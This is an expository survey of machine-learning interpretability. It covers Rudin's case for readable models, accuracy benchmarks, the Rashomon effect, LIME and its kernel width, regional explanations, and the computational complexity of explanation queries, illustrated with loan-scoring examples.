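The best-known claim is that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. Rudin makes it most strongly for structured data with meaningful features, where simple and complex models often perform about equally well after preprocessing. The rule list above, for example, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. She extends the claim to computer vision, where she thinks makers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. She adds that readability can raise accuracy. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, but interpreting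 the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them helped much more than the choice of algorithm. Lipton, by contrast, worries that a hospital might choose a transparent model to win doctors' trust and give up predictions that would have improved care.

Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right for 90 per cent of cases is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and the reader can't tell which cases those are. This argument is convincing for a second model that imitates the whole of the first, but it does not cover every post hoc method. For example, "You would have been approved with a debt of 14,000" is exactly true of the lender's model without imitating it. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar likewise considers explanations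 of this kind faithful because they report the model's raw predictions, but he agrees with Rudin that methods which divide a prediction among features may be unsuitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

Rudin argues that even a correct explanation can leave out too much. Her example is an image whose saliency map looks nearly the same whether it explains the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The map shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. This is a good reason to distrust saliency maps, but it is little evidence against other methods.

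Her next premise concerns information the model lacks. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to take it into account themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Publishing the list of inputs would fix that without a readable model, but judges would still have to guess how much weight to give the charge relative to the factors already in the score.

Finally, complicated procedures lead to mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, a form with 130 entries will contain at least one error about 73 per cent of the time. However, this risk comes from the number of inputs. It would be just as high for a transparent weighted sum of 130 features, and much lower for a black box with five inputs.

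Rudin's conclusion also assumes that people who can read a model will catch its errors, though she does not list this assumption. The apartment experiments cast doubt on it, since participants who saw the weights were worse at noticing a bad prediction. Those participants were lay people doing an unfamiliar task, and a court or a bank would have more time to inspect a model before using it. Even so, this assumption needs evidence more than any other step in her argument.

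In a later paper, Rudin and colleagues qualify the principle, saying that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions "if possible". Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. She sees the main obstacle as commercial. A company that charges for each prediction can't easily charge for three rules that fit on an index card, and she sees no way around this except through policy.

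### What readability costs in accuracy

Older comparisons favour Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. The paper recommends choosing a complex model only if its advantage is statistically significant and large enough to matter. A lender that handles 10,000 applications would make 100 more mistakes with an 84 per cent accurate model than with an 85 per cent accurate one. Whether being able to read the model is worth those extra mistakes depends on how much harm they do and who bears it.

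The January 2026 benchmark by Billa and colleagues compares readable methods on 216 real datasets, nine for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no classification. For quantities, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, ranked highest, and plain linear models ranked near the bottom. For classification, the boosting machines ranked slightly higher than the rest, most of which were hard to tell apart. The study includes no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing a readable model, but it does show that the size of any loss depends heavily on which readable model is used. Billa and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, centred on additive models, as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

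Benchmarks that do include black boxes are less encouraging. *TabArena* (2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets and ranked them by Elo, the chess rating system. A 400-point lead means the stronger method should win about 91 per cent of the time, according to *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026). *TabArena*'s top four models were two neural networks and two kinds of boosted tree ensemble, none of which a person could read. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* also reports that ensembles are significantly more accurate than single trees.

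Elo counts wins but not their size, so a method that is always better by a tenth of a percentage point gets the same rating as one that is always better by ten points. *TabArena* also tested the data without feature engineering, whereas Rudin expects simple models to catch up on structured data after careful preprocessing. The ranking is good evidence that the most accurate models on tables without feature engineering are complex, but it is a poor guide to how much a lender would lose by using a readable one.

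The best methods have since become even harder for people to read. *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reports that the top ten places on the TabArena leaderboard all belong to tabular foundation models or to systems that automatically tune and combine other models. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2026) describes how one of these foundation models works. Its developers train a neural network once, on artificial tables. A user then supplies the past loans along with the new applicant, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. The network's parameters are the same for every user, so understanding all of them would reveal nothing about loans.

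Rudin and colleagues cite several neural networks for images that gain a good deal of interpretability without losing accuracy, such as ones that compare parts of a picture with typical examples. Interpretable language models are much less developed.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Several models often predict about equally well but have different interpretations. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Japanese film in which four accounts of a murder each fit the events but contradict one another.

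Suppose the lender trains a second model on the same records:

score = 0.04 × income + 0.10 × years of credit history − 2.1

The new model ignores debt. If people with long credit histories tend to have little debt, credit history can serve as a proxy for debt, and the two models could easily be right about the same number of past loans. Both give the refused applicant a score of −0.3. Each explanation is fully faithful to its own model, but the applicant could win approval under the original model by paying off 6,000 of debt, while under the new one paying off debt would not help and the applicant would have to wait three years.

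The effect helps people looking for a readable model. When many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is more likely to be simple, as with the short rule list that matches COMPAS. But it also means the lender chose, perhaps without noticing, which reasons its applicants would hear.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A refused applicant needs to know about the model that made the decision, and its weights are just as relevant if other models exist. An economist who wants to know why people default has a harder task. As Molnar warns, reading a model as a description of the world requires an argument that its structure matches the world, and a good fit isn't enough to show that when a model with different weights fits just as well.

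## Global and local explanations

Doshi-Velez and Kim define global interpretability as knowing what patterns are present in general, such as the key features that govern how galaxies form, and local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision. Researchers who study language models similarly distinguish findings about one prompt from findings about the whole model. Many explanations fall between the two, and some that are called "local" are closer to global.

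### Five levels of scale

In *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter from an earlier edition of his book, Molnar distinguishes five levels, each with its own question:

| Level | Question | Answer in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | How does the algorithm create the model? | It looks for the weights that best match past outcomes |
| Whole model | How does the model make predictions? | The complete formula |
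| Parts of the model | How do the parts affect predictions? | Each thousand of debt lowers the score by 0.05 |
| One prediction | Why did the model make this prediction? | The contributions to one applicant's score |
| Group of predictions | Why did the model make these predictions? | The reasons why it refuses most applicants under 25 |

Understanding the algorithm does not require a trained model. For example, someone can know that image networks learn edge detectors in their lowest layers without knowing what any particular network has learned.

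Understanding the whole model means grasping all of it at once, a stricter test than Lipton's simulatability. Even a linear model with five features fails this test, because nobody can picture a flat surface in five dimensions. A single weight is easier to grasp, but it describes a feature's effect only when the other features stay the same.

A model can be simpler around one case than it is overall. Predicted apartment prices may rise unevenly with size, but near an apartment of 100 square metres, they might rise almost in a straight line from 90 to 110 square metres. To explain a group of predictions, analysts can apply a global method to the group as if it were the whole dataset, or explain each prediction separately and then list or combine the results.

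### Two meanings of "global"

Molnar's earlier chapter uses "global" for understanding the model itself. In the current edition, *Methods Overview* uses it for methods that describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. The lender's formula is global in the first sense because it is the entire model, while a ranking of features by importance is global only in the second sense, because it averages over many applicants.

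Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, write that if people can interpret a model globally, they can explain a single prediction. That is true of someone who knows the lender's formula, but not of someone who knows only averages, because an average may describe none of the cases that went into it.

### A feature that matters but has no average effect

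Take a model with two inputs. The input x1 is a number between −1 and 1, with all values equally likely, and x2 is 0 or 1, like the toss of a fair coin. The model is

f = x1 if x2 = 1, and f = −x1 if x2 = 0

For example, x1 could be how far a loan's length is above or below average, and x2 could be whether the applicant has a permanent job. Longer loans would then raise the score of applicants with permanent jobs and lower the score of those without. Suppose the model is always right, so its error is 0.

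A partial dependence curve shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it for x1, an analyst sets x1 to the same value in every case, runs the model, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. At x1 = 0.8, half the predictions are 0.8 and the other half are −0.8, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 at every other value, so the curve is flat, and an analyst relying on it could wrongly conclude that x1 has no effect.

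Individual conditional expectation curves are computed in the same way as the partial dependence curve but without averaging, so each case has its own curve. Here half of the curves have a slope of +1 and half have a slope of −1, and the partial dependence curve is their average.

Permutation importance, the increase in error after shuffling a feature's values, gives a very different result. Shuffling x1 gives each case another case's value, x1′, but leaves x2 unchanged, so the squared error is (x1 − x1′)². On average, this is twice the variance of x1. That variance is 1/3, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2/3. A model that predicted 0 for every case would have a mean squared error of only 1/3.

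Both global methods are working correctly, yet x1 looks irrelevant in the partial dependence curve and essential when it is permuted. The individual curves show that x1 has a strong effect in every case, but the effects point in opposite directions, so they cancel out in the partial dependence curve. The same happens with x2: its partial dependence curve is also flat, and permuting it also raises the error to 2/3.

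*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) analyses nearly the same function, 3 × x1 × x2 with x2 equal to −1 or 1, and traces such conflicts to interactions, where one feature's effect depends on the value of another. Partial dependence averages interactions away, while individual curves and permutation importance include them in full. Without interactions, the individual curves would all have the same shape, and averaging them would preserve that shape.

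Correlated features cause a separate problem. Giving every applicant a debt of 200,000 creates some with very low incomes and very large debts. Such applicants almost never appear in the data, but the partial dependence curve still averages over them. Carrillo and colleagues point out that individual curves have the same problem. Methods that allow only realistic combinations of feature values can therefore give different results even if the model has no interactions.

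An average also depends on the dataset. If x2 were 1 in 95 per cent of cases, the partial dependence curve for x1 would rise with a slope of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The model would be the same, but its "global" explanation would change from no effect to a strong positive one.

### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the most widely used local methods. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for models that are too complicated to imitate as a whole but may be simple near a single case. To explain one refusal, it works as follows:

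1. **Perturb.** Create several thousand variants of the applicant by changing some of the features.
2. **Query.** Run the model on every variant.
3. **Weight.** Give each variant a weight of exp(−distance² / width²), so that those closer to the applicant count for more.
4. **Fit.** Find the linear model that best imitates the model's predictions on the weighted variants, using only a handful of features.

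LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model, called a surrogate, to the original model's behaviour near that input. The surrogate's weights are the explanation. To fit it, LIME makes variants of the input by removing words from text or greying out patches of an image.

For tabular data, LIME's standard code divides each feature into four ranges, picks a range at random and draws a value from it (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). The variants therefore come from all over the data rather than from near the applicant, and only the weighting makes the explanation local.

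### How wide is "local"?

The width in step 3 determines how quickly a variant's influence fades with distance. Its effect is easy to calculate for the two-input model. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1, the prediction rises one for one with x1. Suppose LIME draws many variants from the same distribution as the data and fits a plain linear model in x1 and x2.

When two variants have the same x1, the one with x2 = 0 gets r = exp(−1/width²) times the weight of the one with x2 = 1. The slope is −1 among variants with x2 = 0 and +1 among those with x2 = 1. The fitted slope is the weighted average of the two, (1 − r) / (1 + r).

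| Width | Relative weight of variants with x2 = 0 | LIME's slope for x1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

LIME nearly reproduces this case's individual curve when the width is narrow, and the flat partial dependence curve when it is wide. The model, the case and the method are the same in every row, so the width alone determines whether the explanation is local.

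In the standard code for tables, the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. The code's weighting formula then gives a variant that differs from the applicant on every feature 41 per cent of the weight of a perfect match, regardless of the number of features, so the neighbourhood is wide. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that, as the width grows without limit, each coefficient comes to depend on the difference between the average prediction for variants in the applicant's range on that feature and the average for all variants, which has little to do with the individual applicant.

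*Green LIME* (2025) notes that choosing a reasonable width is difficult, if not impossible, without knowing the shape of the model's decision surface, but people who knew that shape would have much less need for LIME.

### Why LIME's explanations change

LIME draws its variants at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran it 20 times per case for this reason. Drawing more variants also helps. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of variants grows, although small widths can require a very large number.

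But the values the coefficients settle around still depend on the width. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, explained a random forest's classification of one wine at several widths. At a width of 0.1 every coefficient was zero, and increasing the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on German credit data and found that halving the width reversed the sign of 20 per cent of the coefficients. An applicant could therefore be told that a feature counted against them at one width and in their favour at another.

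The standard code records only the range that each value falls in, so two applicants in all the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. But a small difference that moves one value into another range can also change the explanation completely. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, adds that when an explanation changes, people can't tell which part of the process caused the change.

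Even a stable explanation can be inaccurate. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares LIME with methods whose linear explanations must satisfy a constraint that LIME's can violate. LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times theirs at every degree of locality tested. On all four benchmarks, these methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

LIME does much better on simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of those words. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own weights and unused features get zero, apart from noise. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier theoretical analysis, links the coefficients more generally to the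 model's slopes at the case being explained. Yet in one of its experiments, the model was equally steep in two features and LIME gave one of them a much larger coefficient.

Results are worse when different features matter for different cases. Amoukou and Brunel tested a model that adds x1 and x2 if x6 is 0 or below, and adds x3 and x4 if it is above 0. Only 53 per cent of the features LIME ranked highest were ones the model used for the case being explained. A global method that measures how much accuracy depends on each feature reached 50 per cent, as one would expect if it identified the four features that matter but not which two the model uses in each case. LIME's wide default neighbourhood may partly explain why it did only slightly better.

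### From single cases to the whole model

Carrillo and colleagues suggest that people can build a global understanding from local explanations by moving from single cases to clusters, then to parts of the model, and finally to the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues had already tried a version of this. They wrote an algorithm to choose which cases to show, because people have time to look at only a few.

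The algorithm, called submodular pick, starts by running LIME on every case. It scores a feature as important if the feature has large weights, positive or negative, in many explanations. It then adds one case at a time, always the one whose explanation covers new features with the highest total importance. This greedy procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

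Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick with two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. One scored 94.0 per cent on the original test data but only 57.3 per cent on new web pages, because it relied on features such as email headers. The other scored 88.6 and 69.0 per cent, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse classifier. Online workers saw up to six words of explanation for each of six posts, and most of them picked the better classifier. They did so more often when submodular pick chose the posts than when the posts were chosen at random.

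In another experiment, 27 graduate students looked at ten predictions from a classifier that the researchers had deliberately trained to recognise wolves by snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. So ten local explanations can be enough to find a global fault, at least when the classifier relies on a single cue that appears in many cases.

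The two-input model would be harder for submodular pick. Because the algorithm ignores the sign of a weight, a case with x2 = 1 already covers both features, and a case with x2 = 0 adds no coverage. The algorithm could easily show a person two cases in which x1 raises the prediction and none in which it lowers it.

Averaging local explanations has a related weakness. The individual slopes of +1 and −1 average to 0, matching the flat partial dependence curve. Averaging their absolute values gives 1, which identifies x1 as important but does not show that the direction of its effect varies. Global rankings based on Shapley values usually average absolute values, so they also lose the direction.

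### Regional explanations

One remedy is to split the cases by x2 before averaging. Among cases with x2 = 1, the partial dependence curve for x1 then has a slope of +1 and matches every individual curve. Among the rest, its slope is −1. Permuting x1 still raises the error to 2/3 in each group, so both global methods now show that x1 matters. Permuting x2 within a group has no effect, because all cases in the group have the same x2 value.

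Researchers call such explanations regional. Finding the right split is hard when nobody understands the model yet. The GRANITE method grows a small decision tree over the features. At each step, it picks the split that most reduces the disagreement between two kinds of explanation, such as the individual curves and their average.

Herbinger and colleagues tried GRANITE on a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. The overall curve for time of day mixed two patterns, with rush-hour peaks on working days and an afternoon peak on other days. GRANITE separated them by splitting the data into working days and other days. On new data, a single split left 30 per cent of the original disagreement between individual and average curves. Trees two levels deep left 12 per cent, and trees three levels deep, with up to eight regions, left 4 per cent.

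Explaining a model region by region works best when effects change abruptly. For the model x1 × x2, with x2 anywhere between −1 and 1, two equal regions would leave a quarter of the squared disagreement and four would leave a sixteenth, but no finite number would remove it all. Each extra region also gives people another set of curves to read. GRANITE can limit the number of regions by leaving interactions between pairs of features in the explanation, since people can still plot these interactions.

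Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, looks for regions by calculating how much worse each prediction becomes without each feature, grouping the cases with similar results, and reporting the averages for each group. R-LOCO scored 97 per cent on the test where LIME scored 53 per cent. That test suits R-LOCO well because the model consists of two regions with different active features. On a harder function with several interactions, R-LOCO scored 67 per cent and LIME scored 44 per cent.

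The basic version of R-LOCO fails on the two-input model, as Amoukou and Brunel show with an equivalent function. The best available prediction is 0 if either x1 or x2 is removed. Both features therefore get a score of x1² whatever the value of x2, so the scores don't distinguish the groups.

They propose adding the signed change in the prediction, which they expect to separate the groups. That would work if x1 were always positive. Here, though, the cases (x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1) and (x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0) both have a prediction of 0.5, so all their scores are still identical. The repaired method could sort the cases by the sign of the prediction, but not by x2. GRANITE avoids this problem because it tries splits on the features themselves.

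Developers can also build regions into a model from the start. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes additive models that can give a feature several curves, each for a different region of the other features. The paper links the error from using one curve in a region to how much the individual effects vary around that curve. In the two-input model, a single curve for x1 would have a squared error of 1/3, while two curves, one for each value of x2, would have none.

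### Global surrogates

A global surrogate imitates a complex model on the whole dataset, as ProPublica's linear model imitated COMPAS. The analyst runs the complex model on all the cases and trains a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, to reproduce its predictions instead of the real outcomes. Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, stress that a surrogate has to be interpretable, since it would otherwise be pointless. A common measure of success is R², the share of the variation in the complex model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces.

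A surrogate's form affects what it can reveal. A plain linear surrogate of the two-input model predicts 0 for everyone and has an R² of 0. An ordinary greedy decision tree also has trouble, because the average prediction is 0 on both sides of any first split, so no first split improves the fit. Yet a tree that began with x2 could then approximate the model closely. A surrogate that splits on x2 and fits a line to each group would reproduce the model exactly.

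An analyst who sees an R² of 0 at least knows that something is wrong. But if x2 is 1 in 95 per cent of cases, the best linear surrogate is 0.9 × x1, with an R² of 0.81, which many analysts would accept. The surrogate gives the effect of x1 the wrong sign for the other 5 per cent, so any applicant in that group who followed it would change x1 in the wrong direction.

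## How hard explanations are to compute for different models

A surrogate with a good R² can still be wrong about particular applicants. Other explanations are provably correct, but computing one may take impractically long. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) defined one model class as more interpretable than another, for a given question about predictions, if that question is computationally easier to answer for the first class. They call such questions explainability queries. They wanted to know whether this definition would match the common belief that linear models and trees are readable and neural networks are not.

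### Queries about a small model

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a steady income and low debt. It refuses everyone else. One approved applicant has a steady income and low debt but no guarantor. Barceló and colleagues' queries work out as follows:

- **Check a sufficient reason.** A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's features that settles the decision, whatever the other features are. Steady income and low debt together are one. Steady income alone is not, because the lender refuses people with a steady income, high debt and no guarantor.
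- **Find the smallest sufficient reason.** Here it has two features, steady income and low debt.
- **Find the smallest change.** This is the fewest features that would have to differ for the decision to be reversed. Here the answer is one, since losing the steady income would be enough, and so would high debt. (Whether a person could make such a change is a separate matter.)
- **Count completions.** Fix some features and count how many combinations of the others lead to approval. With a steady income fixed, the lender approves 3 of the 4 combinations of debt and guarantor.

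With three features, a computer can answer all of these queries by checking all 8 kinds of applicant. With 30 features there are about a billion kinds, and with 300 there are more kinds than atoms in the observable universe. Answering a query for a large model therefore requires a shortcut that uses the model's form, and such shortcuts don't exist for every form.

### What the complexity classes mean

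Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows, in the worst case, as the problem gets bigger.

- **Polynomial time:** the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the power is 3, doubling the size multiplies the work by about 8. Computer scientists treat these problems as the tractable ones.
- **NP:** a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. If someone claims that changing two features would reverse a decision, the evidence is the changed application, and running the model on it settles the matter.
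- **coNP:** a "no" answer has such evidence. A single counterexample shows that a set of features is not a sufficient reason.
- **Σ₂ᵖ:** even checking a proposed "yes" answer can require solving a coNP problem.
- **#P:** the task is to count solutions, which can be much harder than finding one.

A complexity class's complete problems are the hardest problems in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. All the comparisons below depend on that belief or on similar ones. For a given query, one model class counts as strictly more interpretable than another if answering the query for the first is in some complexity class and answering it for the second is hard for a strictly larger class.

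Barceló and colleagues proved these results for models with yes-or-no features:

| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

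A decision diagram is like a decision tree except that its branches may rejoin, so every decision tree is also a decision diagram. The NP-complete entry holds even when the model is a decision tree. The linear models here add up weights and compare the total with a cut-off.

Explanations are never easier to compute for neural networks than for the other two models, which fits the common belief. This is not very surprising, because a neural network can reproduce any logical formula of similar size, including those hardest to analyse.

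### Why neither trees nor linear models win

The guarantor rule can be written as a linear model or as a tree. The linear model gives 1 point for a steady income, 1 for low debt and 2 for a guarantor, and approves at 2 points or more. The tree can check for a guarantor first, then a steady income, then low debt.

The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear model because each feature is worth the same number of points whatever the other features are. A computer ranks the applicant's features by how much they support the decision, then fixes them in that order until the decision holds whatever values the remaining features take. With only the steady income fixed, the lowest possible total is 1, which is too low. With low debt fixed as well, it is 2, so these two features are enough.

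The path an applicant follows through a decision tree is always a sufficient reason for the decision, but it may be longer than necessary. In the tree above, the applicant's path runs through "no guarantor", "steady income" and "low debt", although the last two are enough to determine the decision. In a large tree, how much fixing one feature helps depends on which others are fixed, so no simple ranking of features finds the smallest sufficient set.

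Counting is easier for the tree than for a linear model, because each leaf covers a known share of the combinations. With a steady income fixed, half of the combinations have a guarantor and another quarter have low debt without one, for a total of 3/4. A linear model requires counting how many combinations of weights reach the cut-off. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves counting the ways to pack items without exceeding a weight limit.

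Counting is easier for linear models than for neural networks, although the two can seem equally hard. Barceló and colleagues show that counting for a linear model takes polynomial time if the weights are small whole numbers, and that a close approximation takes polynomial time for any weights. Under standard assumptions, neither result holds for neural networks.

Under a further assumption, and with a limit on the precision of the weights, shallow networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable than deep ones with 36 for the smallest-change query. The general theorem compares networks of 3t + 3 layers with networks of 9t + 27, so it does not show whether 6-layer networks are more interpretable than 12-layer ones.

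### Reasons that hold for every applicant

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the approach to whole models. Let S be a set of features, f the model and x an applicant. S is a local sufficient reason for x if

f(x's values on S, z's values elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible applicant z

and a global sufficient reason if this holds for every x as well. In the guarantor model, the smallest global sufficient reason contains all three features. Income decides the case of someone with low debt and no guarantor, debt decides the case of someone with a steady income and no guarantor, and a guarantor decides the case of anyone without a steady income.

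A duality links local and global reasons. A contrastive reason for an applicant is a set of features whose change could reverse that applicant's decision. A global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every applicant, because if it missed one, those features could change and reverse the decision. A set that overlaps with every set in a collection is called a hitting set, so the smallest global sufficient reason is the smallest hitting set of all the local contrastive reasons.

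A global contrastive reason is a set of features whose change could reverse anyone's decision. Conversely, the smallest such set is the smallest hitting set of all the local sufficient reasons. In the guarantor model, income and guarantor form one such smallest set, and debt and guarantor form another.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate the duality with the contrastive reasons {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. The set {2, 4} hits all three because it shares at least one feature with each. The example shows how hitting sets work, but no model could have exactly this collection. If changing features 1 and 2 together reverses a decision, changing them one at a time must reverse it at one of the two steps. For the applicant at that step, a single feature is a contrastive reason. The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore the set of features that can each reverse somebody's decision on their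 own.

There is only one such list, as Bassan and colleagues prove by another route. A single prediction can have an enormous number of minimal reasons. If a lender approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 smallest sufficient reasons. This difference between one list and many explains much of the following table:

| Smallest sufficient reason | For one applicant | For every applicant |
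|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | Polynomial |
| Linear models | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Neural networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The global question is easier for trees and networks because a computer can test each feature separately instead of searching through sets of features. In a tree, it can test a feature by comparing pairs of leaves. Each test is still hard for a network, but the computer has to run far fewer of them.

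For linear models the order is reversed. A scorecard might give 40 points each for steady income, low debt and home ownership, give 10 for a long credit history, and approve applicants who score at least 80. Credit history then never affects the decision, because the other features can total only 0, 40, 80 or 120, and 10 points would make a difference only to a total from 70 to 79. If the cut-off were 90, credit history would decide the outcome for every applicant with exactly two of the other features. The weight is 10 in both cases, so it does not show whether the feature ever matters. With many precise weights, checking whether any combination falls in the critical range is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is computationally hard. It is easy for a scorecard with small whole numbers, because a computer can list every total that the features can reach.

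Bassan and colleagues say their result for linear models supports Molnar's view that the models' weights explain single decisions better than overall behaviour. The support is limited, because Molnar's reasons in *Scope of Interpretability* concern what people can hold in mind. His example of a linear model that nobody can picture has five features. If each were a yes-or-no feature, a computer would have only 32 combinations to check. The limit on human memory also applies to large trees, but the theorem suggests that a tree's overall behaviour is easier to compute explanations for than its single decisions.

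Requiring a reason to hold for every possible applicant is also very strict. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that global reasons of this kind often include nearly every feature. They study a relaxed version, which is closer to the average behaviour that Molnar calls "global" in *Methods Overview*. Take two random applicants with the same values on the chosen features, and ask how often they get the same decision. If all 8 kinds of applicant are equally common, the guarantor model gives:

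| Features known | Same decision |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Guarantor | 81% |
| Guarantor and income | 87.5% |
| Guarantor and debt | 87.5% |
| All three | 100% |

At a threshold of 80 per cent, the guarantor alone is enough. At 85 per cent, two answers tie for smallest, so the relaxed version doesn't always have a unique smallest answer, as the strict version does.

Knowing more features also never lowers the average, so a computer can start with all the features and drop them one by one until removing any other would take the average below the target. This method can fail for a single applicant, because fixing an extra feature can lower the figure for that applicant. The lender approves 5 of the 8 combinations when nothing is fixed, but only 1 of 4 when "no guarantor" is fixed.

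Bassan and colleagues prove that the global search takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, if the averages come from a fixed dataset. The local equivalent remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. The global search guarantees only that no feature can be removed from its answer, so a different set may be smaller. Its percentages describe the applicants in the dataset, who may differ from future ones.

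### Additive models, ensembles and Shapley values

Additive models add up one curve per feature. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found that whether these models are as easy to explain as linear ones depends on the inputs. Finding a smallest sufficient reason requires the highest and lowest points of each curve. If every feature takes one of a few listed values, a computer can find these points by trying every value. If features are continuous, the task remains easy for splines, which are smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces, but becomes hard if each curve is a neural network or a boosted tree ensemble, as in explainable boosting machines. Dividing each feature into a few ranges before training avoids the problem, and many developers of additive models already do this.

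Even in the hard cases, explanations are easier to compute when a model leaves out interactions between features. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the standard approach for an ordinary network, which removes features one at a time while a verifier, a program that proves facts about the network, confirms that the remaining features are sufficient for the prediction. The resulting set has no superfluous features but may not be the smallest. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), finding the smallest sufficient set for an additive network without interactions takes a number of verifier calls that grows only in proportion to the number of features. These guarantees cover changes within a chosen distance of the input, not every possible input.

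*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that combining just two linear models in an ensemble is enough to make checking a sufficient reason computationally hard. One model can test whether a total is at least some target and the other whether it is at most that target, so together they can encode the subset-sum problem. Making the individual models smaller does not remove the difficulty if their number is unlimited.

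Explanations of tree ensembles are easier to compute when there are few trees. For k trees with m leaves each, most of the queries take roughly mᵏ steps. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations of leaves, which a computer can handle. The ensemble of 500 trees of depth 6 mentioned earlier could have 64⁵⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 904 digits. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This makes computation easier, but people may find a deep tree hard to understand.

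For Shapley values, much depends on how the method fills in features that it treats as unknown. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three ways:

- **Baseline:** take the missing values from one reference applicant.
- **Interventional:** draw them from the population, ignoring the features already known.
- **Conditional:** draw them only from people who share the known features.

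For decision trees, linear regression and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs, two of the three versions of exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time. The third, the conditional version, is NP-hard even for a single tree when the population is a recorded dataset. If the trees in an ensemble vote on a class instead, all three versions are hard to compute. For neural networks, exact Shapley values are hard to compute even with a single reference applicant.

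*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that, for networks whose values are restricted to two levels, exact Shapley values are tractable if the network's width is fixed but remain hard if only its depth is fixed. Barceló and colleagues found that depth made the smallest change harder to find, so a network's shape affects different explanations in different ways.

### Ease for a computer and ease for a person

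The main objection is that a computer can easily answer a question about a model without the answer helping a person understand the model. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) complained that the paper linked interpretability to complexity "by definition", although interpretability is subjective. The reviewer suggested looking for a correlation between the two instead.

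Another reviewer questioned why a sufficient reason had to be the smallest, and gave a counterexample in which this requirement makes an easily readable rule hard to explain. The rule lists alternative routes to approval, like the guarantor rule but longer. For an approved applicant, the smallest reason is the shortest route that the applicant satisfies, but for a refused applicant, it is the smallest set of unmet conditions that blocks every route. Finding that set is a hitting-set problem again, which is NP-hard when there are many routes.

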